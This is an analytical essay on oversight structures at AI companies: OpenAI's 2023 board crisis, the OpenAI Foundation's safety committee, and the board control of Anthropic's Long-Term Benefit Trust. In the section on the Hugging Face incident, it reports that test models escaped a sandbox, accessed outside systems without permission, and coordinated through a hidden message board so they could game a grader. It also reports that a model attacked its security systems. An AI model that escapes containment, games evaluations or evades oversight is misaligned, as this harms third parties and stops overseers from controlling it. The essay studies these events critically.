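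Engineers who resign from a company usually scatter to different employers, losing their colleagues and unvested shares. Microsoft's offer removed much of this difficulty by giving everyone the same place to go, with Altman already there. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, according to *OpenAI governance by force*, by the research firm Sacra. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it could offer to continue much of the company's work under another name.

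Staff also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive was about to lead a share purchase that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sacra put the minimum pay of technical staff at $925,000 a year, about a third of it in cash and the rest, roughly $620,000, in equity. If OpenAI had collapsed, that equity could have become worthless. The outside directors held no equity, which kept them independent but also meant that they would not share the loss staff were being asked to bear.

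The directors might still have kept some support if they had explained themselves, but they offered staff little beyond the single sentence about candour. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". The vote had depended on secrecy, which also kept the directors from finding out how staff would react or preparing anyone to defend the decision.

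Mowshowitz regards why the directors stayed silent as the biggest unanswered question of the affair. They may have been protecting the executives who had confided in them, or following legal advice. They may also have realised that much of their written evidence was secondhand. If so, explaining more would also have been risky, because Altman could have answered them point by point.

Toner's remark about destroying the company shows why the directors had so little to bargain with. The Charter allows for circumstances in which OpenAI should give up its own position, and in 2019 the company said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values. A board willing to accept the company's destruction should be hard to threaten, but in November 2023 the staff would have continued similar work at Microsoft, whose board had no duty to OpenAI's mission. If the directors had refused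 to give way, the nonprofit would have lost control and development of the technology would have continued.

### The case that the board was wrong

Some observers think the directors deserved to lose. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter accept the usual criticism that mission-minded directors may do too little, but argue that these directors may also do too much, because they own no shares and don't answer to investors. They compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to end sales by its Israeli licensee in 2021. The parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

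Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The directors nearly wiped out the investors and then lost their seats, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that such guardians "can be worse than useless".

The criticism of how the board acted is convincing, and Sutskever largely shares it. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought that the directors meant well and that dismissing Altman was a mistake, though not an unreasonable one. Achiam added that even if they had been right, they owed everyone a clear explanation.

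It is harder to show that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe. Researchers might have left anyway, particularly if the complaints about Altman were accurate. Fried and Reiter also have only two cases of fully insulated guardians, and one is from an ice cream company. Staff and investors forced the board to reverse its decision, but that is little evidence of whether the board had judged Altman correctly.

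The campaign group Public Citizen drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. In a letter to California's attorney general, it argued that the board lost its place for trying to do its core job, which suggested that the nonprofit was the subordinate partner. Toner and McCauley similarly wrote, in the essay quoted by Business Insider, that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they called for government regulation. Taylor's board rejected their account of Altman but agreed that AI needs effective regulation, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

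### What the staff letter was for

The letter complicates the expectation that staff participation will make AI companies safer. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote, but for a few days they had something close to a veto, which is near the top of Arnstein's ladder of participation. They used it against the board, the only body with a legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit.

According to the South China Morning Post, the employees who signed the letter wrote that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company, testified in 2026 that she signed because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Some other signatories probably cared mostly about the share sale, and others about Altman or their teams, but the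 total of 747 signatures does not show how many people signed for each reason.

Her reasoning also shows how much it mattered that the only options on offer to staff were Altman's return or OpenAI's collapse. The board had given them no evidence that OpenAI could carry on under someone else. By March 2024 the new board had added an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on the company's mission. The nonprofit kept its legal control through the restructuring of October 2025, and its directors can still replace the company's board at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out.

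## The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee since 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. The business would have become an ordinary public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would have hired its own staff and run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

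Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to deal with Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it has its headquarters. Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the negotiations moved on to the terms.

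When the restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI said the Foundation held 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps and its right to govern any AGI the company builds.

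Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had criticised the original plan, counted 20 concessions that Bonta and Jennings obtained in return for not objecting. Some, such as OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California, have little to do with safety. The three most important for safety decisions cover what the company's directors may consider, who appoints them, and who can stop a release.

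### What the attorneys general obtained

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and must disregard stockholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than the usual balancing duty of directors at a public benefit corporation (PBC). If a month of extra testing would cost $2 billion in sales, directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI Group's directors would have to ignore it.

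This does not guarantee a cautious decision. A director may sincerely believe that humanity gains from having a useful model a month sooner, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful competitors. Both arguments concern the mission and favour release. The rule's scope is also unclear. Not For Private Gain regretted that it does not explicitly extend to lobbying, for example, and OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue.

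The Foundation also holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its whole 26% stake.

Other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025 they held 74% of the company. At those stakes, and assuming one vote per share, the owners of about nine-tenths of their shares would have to agree to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, and Microsoft could block the vote by abstaining. The Foundation would lose this protection if it sold its shares. It would still appoint the replacements, but shareholders could keep removing directors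 they found too cautious.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board has the power to stop a release. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, Altman was one of its four members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Its chair is now Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. The chair cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get.

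The SSC can require safety measures up to and including halting a release, even if the model has passed every threshold in OpenAI's framework. The company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. These powers go well beyond those of the Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations the chief executive can reject.

The Foundation's full board could presumably replace the SSC's members or narrow its authority. It must notify Bonta's office before any material change, and he could go to court, but the agreement does not say he has to approve the change. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers.

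### Nine people on both boards

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. The table shows how the numbers have changed. Its last column shows how many of these shared directors the Foundation-only directors would need on their side to win a vote on the Foundation's board, assuming a simple majority decides.

| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Foundation only | Shared directors needed for a majority |
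|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 4 of 7 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 5 of 9 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 4 of 9 |

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. About a year after the restructuring, the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* still listed 11 directors, of whom only Kolter and Christiano served solely on the Foundation's board.

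Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline in the California agreement, which gave OpenAI a year to ensure that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter served only on the nonprofit's board. A strict reading of "current" might exclude Christiano, who was a newcomer, but Delaware's version simply requires two such directors, and *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that he meets the condition. If an existing director had left the company's board instead, eight of ten Foundation directors would have had divided loyalties from serving on both boards, rather than nine of eleven.

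Christiano's qualifications are harder to fault. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, worked on the now standard method of training models with human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He can still take part in the SSC's decisions, but the government also loses his help in testing other companies' models.

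OpenAI says the Foundation and the company share directors because separate boards would lead to "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, since the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 knew too little about the company and had too few allies inside it. Directors who sit on both boards should be better informed. But the Foundation's main power over the company is to remove its directors, and nine of the eleven people voting on a removal would be deciding about themselves and their closest colleagues.

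Adam D'Angelo, one of the nine, is the only remaining member of the board that removed and reinstated Altman in 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy. He also serves on the SSC. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that D'Angelo, Altman and Greg Brockman own equity in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. The mission-only rule requires directors to disregard stockholders' interests, but it cannot remove a director's own financial interest in OpenAI's growth.

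### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter testified about the SSC's record in the Musk v. Altman trial in 2026. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, he recalled two occasions when the committee "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking questions or requesting more data before a final review. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

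This is sworn evidence that the committee has changed safety decisions, and nobody has shown that the board that dismissed Altman did so. The requests for data may reveal more than the formal requests, because they suggest that managers wait for the committee's review before releasing a model.

OpenAI has not disclosed which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. A three-day delay to finish a report and a three-month delay to build new safeguards would both fit his description. Some of the delays may predate the restructuring. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has rarely asked for anything they would oppose.

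### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, took part. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they were mostly trying to learn how an automatic grader worked so they could cheat on a cybersecurity test.

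OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what was happening. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with those that Forlini and Not For Private Gain took from the company's technical report.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
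| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". |
| July 5 | The security team opened an incident after an outage and made repairs. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board. |
| July 7 | Staff resumed the cybersecurity tests. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had announced an intrusion the day before, to ask as a customer whether its own data was affected. |
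| July 19 | An internal alert flagged unusual activity, and staff began stopping the tests. |
| July 20 | Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility. |

In a July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. This is true of the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had made the attack public three days earlier. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

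OpenAI has disclosed far less about what the SSC knew. In July it said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls and their effect on research. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. Both statements cover the response to the incident. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, and the August account does not mention the committee.

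The SSC probably knew little before July 19. OpenAI concedes that its staff escalated early warnings poorly and that some signals should have triggered an earlier response. If one team's observations did not reach the leaders handling a related incident five weeks later, they probably did not reach a committee of part-time directors either.

The SSC's best-known power, to halt releases, may also have been of little use, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee oversees model development too, and its right to require safety measures might let it stop a test or a training run. Whether it can do so in practice probably depends on the unpublished contract.

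OpenAI eventually cut off researchers' access to the prototype. It also paused the use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, then checked projects individually before letting them resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed. OpenAI describes all of these as the company's decisions and doesn't say who made them or whether the committee asked for any of them.

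OpenAI now also requires staff to pause an activity when an automated monitor raises a severe alert about it, unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but its summary does not give the SSC a role in either decision.

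At OpenAI's request, the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research checked part of this account by examining the models' behaviour, and published a 91-page report. Their investigation covered only July 7 to July 13, so it left out the warnings in May and June and the company's response after the breach. For those periods the public still depends mostly on OpenAI's own report, which omits the exact instructions that researchers gave the models.

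### Astra and the two safety frameworks

OpenAI was still investigating the incident when it had to decide what to do about Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, warned that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

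The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no specific safeguards for a Critical model, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical without adding these safeguards, and was improvising protections that the framework should have set out in advance. OpenAI had also not updated the framework to reflect the restructuring or the SSC's power to halt a release.

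OpenAI largely accepts that the framework needs work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, it promised a revision covering training as well as deployment. It also has evidence that the delay was useful. OpenAI reports that in one test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems when they could not solve a task, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. The company initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

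These results are encouraging, but OpenAI chose the safeguards, tested them and decided they were sufficient within about four weeks. An independent committee with an approval right would be most valuable in this situation. The SSC may well have reviewed Astra before its release, but the September 1 announcement does not mention such a review. Christiano joined the committee six days after the release.

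Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026, a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework contains no commitment to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI works with outside evaluators under the older framework, but under the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging risks and safeguards, and it applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally.

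OpenAI can be penalised in California for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, so it has a stronger legal reason to follow this document than the stricter one. The law may be part of the reason the framework is weaker, since a company that can be penalised for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. The Hugging Face incident involved an unreleased prototype, which a framework focused on released models can miss. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also raises doubt about whether Europe's reporting rules cover the prototype.

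The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI has not kept even these narrower commitments. It says the company failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Part-time directors and their incentives

Not For Private Gain doubts that the SSC, made up of part-time directors, has the resources to use its powers. In September 2026 it could find no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

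The 2025 agreement requires OpenAI Group to provide, free of charge, the staff, models and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So if the Safety and Security Committee lacks staff, the Foundation may not have asked for them. The committee may also benefit from the outside evaluators who began working inside OpenAI in November 2026 under the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, if their findings reach it.

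Money could influence the Foundation as well. It holds a warrant, a right to receive extra shares, that pays out if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. At ten times the October 2025 price, the Foundation's existing stake would be worth about $1.3 trillion if it kept all its shares. OpenAI presents these holdings as a way to fund the mission. Not For Private Gain worries that they reward speed and could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The concern is reasonable, although the directors would not receive this money, and the Foundation could also lose a lot of money if a dangerous release damaged the company.

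The criticism about OpenAI's mission statement is weaker, because changing the public description looks bad but does not alter the directors' duty on safety. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) took the new wording as a sign that profits now come first. But under the California agreement, the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, stays the same, and the company's directors must follow that mission in safety decisions.

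*OpenAI Report Card* also wrongly claims that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. The agreement instead requires the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain is more careful and credits OpenAI with the delays Kolter described and with pausing work on Astra. Its main complaint is that too little is public for anyone to tell whether the oversight works.

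OpenAI claims in *Built to benefit everyone* that it has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, concludes that the leading AI companies put money ahead of mission whenever the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. The delays and the training pause are hard to reconcile with such a broad conclusion, because OpenAI lost time and revenue through them. But the pause came only after a public embarrassment, and a conventional company might have done the same to protect its reputation.

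### Investigations, the annual report and the share listing

The attorneys general can sue the Foundation's directors, and they also have regular access to OpenAI's leaders. Senior company managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. In September 2026, Bonta's office announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident.

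California's Attorney General has also sued. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the case may not test the mission-only rule or the SSC's powers. It could still produce evidence about who knew what, as the Musk trial did.

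Other investigations deal mostly with different matters. In June 2026, a group of 42 state attorneys general began investigating user safety, data practices and child protection at OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). A US House committee is examining Altman's business dealings. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

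OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked the company to explain in the first report what the SSC had done and what it knew before the July incident. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed on October 28, but no report appears to have come out by early December 2026. The agreement sets no exact date, so OpenAI may argue that the report is not yet late.

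OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), and by September it was reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive the listing. US companies must disclose their charters and major risks before they list, so the prospectus may contain answers to some of these questions before the mission report does.

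## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before and after the share listing

Anthropic reached the stock market before OpenAI. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and investors bought 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic also sold shares privately to several of its suppliers and expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees.

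The new shareholders have little say in how Anthropic spends this money. The company's seven co-founders hold just over half of the ordinary votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, appoints most of the board. That majority may not be enough to stop a dangerous release, because one of the trust's seats comes with a condition that could decide a close vote.

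### A different kind of stockholder

Anthropic justified the trust in 2023 with an argument about externalities, a deal's effects on people outside it. Customers who dislike Anthropic's terms can negotiate or leave, but members of the public have no contract with the company, so they can't charge it for exposing them to the risk of disaster. The founders thought public benefit status alone gave directors too little reason to consider these people.

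Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a stockholder with the same purpose as the company, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Legally, it is a purpose trust. After a funding round in 2023, Anthropic added Class T stock to its charter and gave all of it to the trust. The stock carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors.

Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over strategy or day-to-day management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees do have a broad right to request information and resources. The company can refuse some requests, according to Morley and colleagues, for example to keep customer information confidential or to avoid an expense far greater than the benefit to the trust.

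The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Notice would give the trust time to work through its directors to prevent the transfer.

Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on extreme events. For example, they might ensure that executives have an incentive to check a model for catastrophic risks even if the company would lose its lead by doing so. A trust that rarely intervenes could therefore be working as planned, so it is hard to judge the trust by its record.

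The company called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend it. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. A supermajority of stockholders can also make a change without the trustees, and the supermajority required grows over time.

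Critics objected early to this last route because it lets investors override the body that is supposed to restrain them. One commenter on the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* distinguished between governance that is "ineffective by design" and governance that is "ineffective in practice". The override might be a design flaw, but the bigger problem in practice during the first few years was that the trust had appointed so few directors.

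### Three years to a majority

Under the 2023 plan, the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

The trust appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. It added Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025 and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, in February 2026. By then the board had grown to seven seats, and that month the trust gained the right to fill four of them. On April 14 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority.

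The trust might have gained these seats sooner. One milestone in the charter depended on the board determining that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, a strange arrangement because it let the directors decide when the trust would gain more power over them. A comment on a forum copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* cites an estimate that the company had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. That figure is only roughly comparable to the milestone, because the charter has its own definition of funds raised.

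The majority lasted only a few weeks, until Jay Kreps resigned in May and left trust appointees with three of the six filled seats. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7, when loops urged the trust to fill it. The trustees had a right to a majority but did not use it for more than four months, although nobody had overruled them or taken a seat away from them.

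### The trustees and the directors they chose

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures (which supports charitable projects) and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. By October 2026 only Shah was still a trustee, and he was the chair.

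The newer trustees are better known outside AI. Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October, helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and advises the US government on defence technology. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat had been vacant since August. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left it to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

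Trustees are supposed to be independent of management, but one who might want an executive job later has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it. Cuéllar's move does not show that he was lenient with the company as a trustee.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That fairly describes the current trustees, none of whom built a career in AI safety, although AI safety researchers were not a majority of the original group either. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and experience running large institutions probably helps with that.

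The trust's lack of specialists would matter less if it had appointed some to the board, but its appointees in October came from streaming video, government and pharmaceuticals. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Narasimhan has useful experience from an industry that must prove its products are safe before selling them. But neither member is well placed to find mistakes in a technical argument from managers that a model is safe. OpenAI's equivalent committee, by contrast, now includes Christiano.

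### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on October 26, describes five classes of stock, three of which exist only to distribute votes. The general vote in the table covers most matters stockholders vote on.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | Together, 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
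| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The terms were the same in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company set its share price.

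The single Class F share gives the founders control of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock can't dilute this control. Each founder also owned about 240 million Class A shares. By Lichtenberg's figures, 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together owned roughly a tenth of it. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and each could give away up to 98% without losing a say in how the Class F share votes.

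The founders decide by majority how to cast that vote. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split the same way as the public's Class A votes, so outside investors would decide. A founder loses his or her part in the arrangement if he or she quits, dies, sells too many shares or is removed for cause. No single founder controls the company, but Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, need only two of the other five founders for a majority.

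The listing mostly took power from investors. Before it, holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture capital firms usually buy, elected one director, and common stockholders elected the two Amodeis. Now the general vote fills all three seats, and the founders' 50.1% is enough to win each. Reuters reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (Ya Libnan, 2026) that the Amodeis would keep their seats and that Anthropic had not yet named the third director.

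The trust still has four board seats, but it elects only three of those directors by itself. It nominates the fourth, who is the board's seventh director, but the Associated Press reported shortly before the listing that it can't appoint or remove this person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee. Loops's account of the pre-listing charter mentions no such condition. The condition may be new, or it may previously have been part of a voting agreement between the trust and other stockholders that Anthropic had not published.

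Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have an independent nominating committee. It exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee, where she can help decide whom the trust can appoint.

### A vote on a dangerous model

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous, and all seven directors vote on the release. The three directors elected by the general vote support it. The table shows what the trust could do in four situations, assuming that any director it appoints agrees with the trustees.

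| Who else supports the release | Result | Can the trust reverse it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| One of the trust's three directors, but not the seventh director | 4–3 for release | Yes. It replaces that director, and the vote becomes 4–3 against. |
| The seventh director only | 4–3 for release | No. It needs the nominating committee's consent to remove the seventh director. |
| The seventh director and one of the trust's three | 5–2 for release | No. Replacing its own director only narrows the vote to 4–3. |
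| Nobody, and the seventh seat is empty | 3–3 | No. It needs the committee's consent to fill the seat. |

The seventh director breaks the tie when the other six split evenly. This director doesn't clearly belong to either side, since the trust nominates them and the committee must accept the nomination. A compromise candidate might be the most independent member of the board, but could also be someone both sides expect to avoid confrontation.

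An empty seat may suit the founders better. If the listed company has kept the old rule that the chief executive breaks ties, the committee could refuse every nominee and leave Dario Amodei with the deciding vote. This would look bad, and nothing suggests Anthropic plans to do it. But an even split can arise without a plan, as it did for months in 2026, when trust appointees held only half of the filled seats.

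The example also assumes that the board gets a vote. In 2023 Anthropic expected its board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to transformative AI. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, however, two executives decide on a release and the board is told afterwards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for such a decision to go to the board. Directors oversee the chief executive and can dismiss him, so they can still step in, but only if they learn of the problem in time.

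Replacing a director could easily take longer than releasing a model. The new director would also owe a duty to the company and its purpose, and wouldn't have to vote as the trustees wanted. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors must go to the effort of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority". As the table shows, the trust can remove three of the seven directors by itself, but needs the committee's help to remove four, which would be a majority.

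OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, which is a much more direct power than the LTBT has. The LTBT is more independent in one respect, because its trustees are separate from the board they oversee, unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. A body of separate trustees who could halt a release themselves would be stronger than either.

### Who could abolish the trust

Before the listing, overriding the trustees reportedly required an 85% supermajority of stockholders. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined the charter in 2024 and found voting thresholds for changing the trust, though the trust agreement itself was not public.

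The 85% figure may no longer apply. Loops read the charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026 and found no provision for other shareholders to override the trust. Even converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. Loops concluded that the power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had still not published.

The prospectus then changed the voting arrangements again. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This suggests that the Class E shares, which carry votes only on what Popular AI calls "specified protections", are partly meant to protect the trust's powers, so that neither the founders nor the employees could override the trust alone.

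If an 85% threshold applied to the new general vote, the founders would have 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points from the Class A shares, or about 70% of the votes those shares carry. Public investors couldn't reach 85% without the founders. Under either rule, neither outside investors nor the founders could abolish the trust alone.

Employees may willingly side with management against a board, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they backed their chief executive. Anthropic's employees are in a much stronger position than OpenAI's were, since they have a formal vote and may be able to reject a change the founders want. Their position is close to partnership on Arnstein's ladder. Whether it protects the trust depends on whom they believe in a dispute, and they know the founders far better than they know a former Federal Reserve chair.

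### What the trust is known to have influenced

The trust most clearly affects who sits on the board. Its effect on safety decisions is harder to establish. According to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or management. They have a few narrow approval rights, and beyond those they can advise managers or change directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, states in its summary that the trust can stop company decisions, which is too strong as a general description.

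The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust most of its approval rights, such as the veto over external reviewers and the approval of Risk Reports that rely heavily on "marginal risk". The right to request an external review, which the trust gained in April 2026, may be more useful because it lets the trustees get technical advice from someone other than Anthropic's managers. They need such advice more now that Christiano is no longer a trustee.

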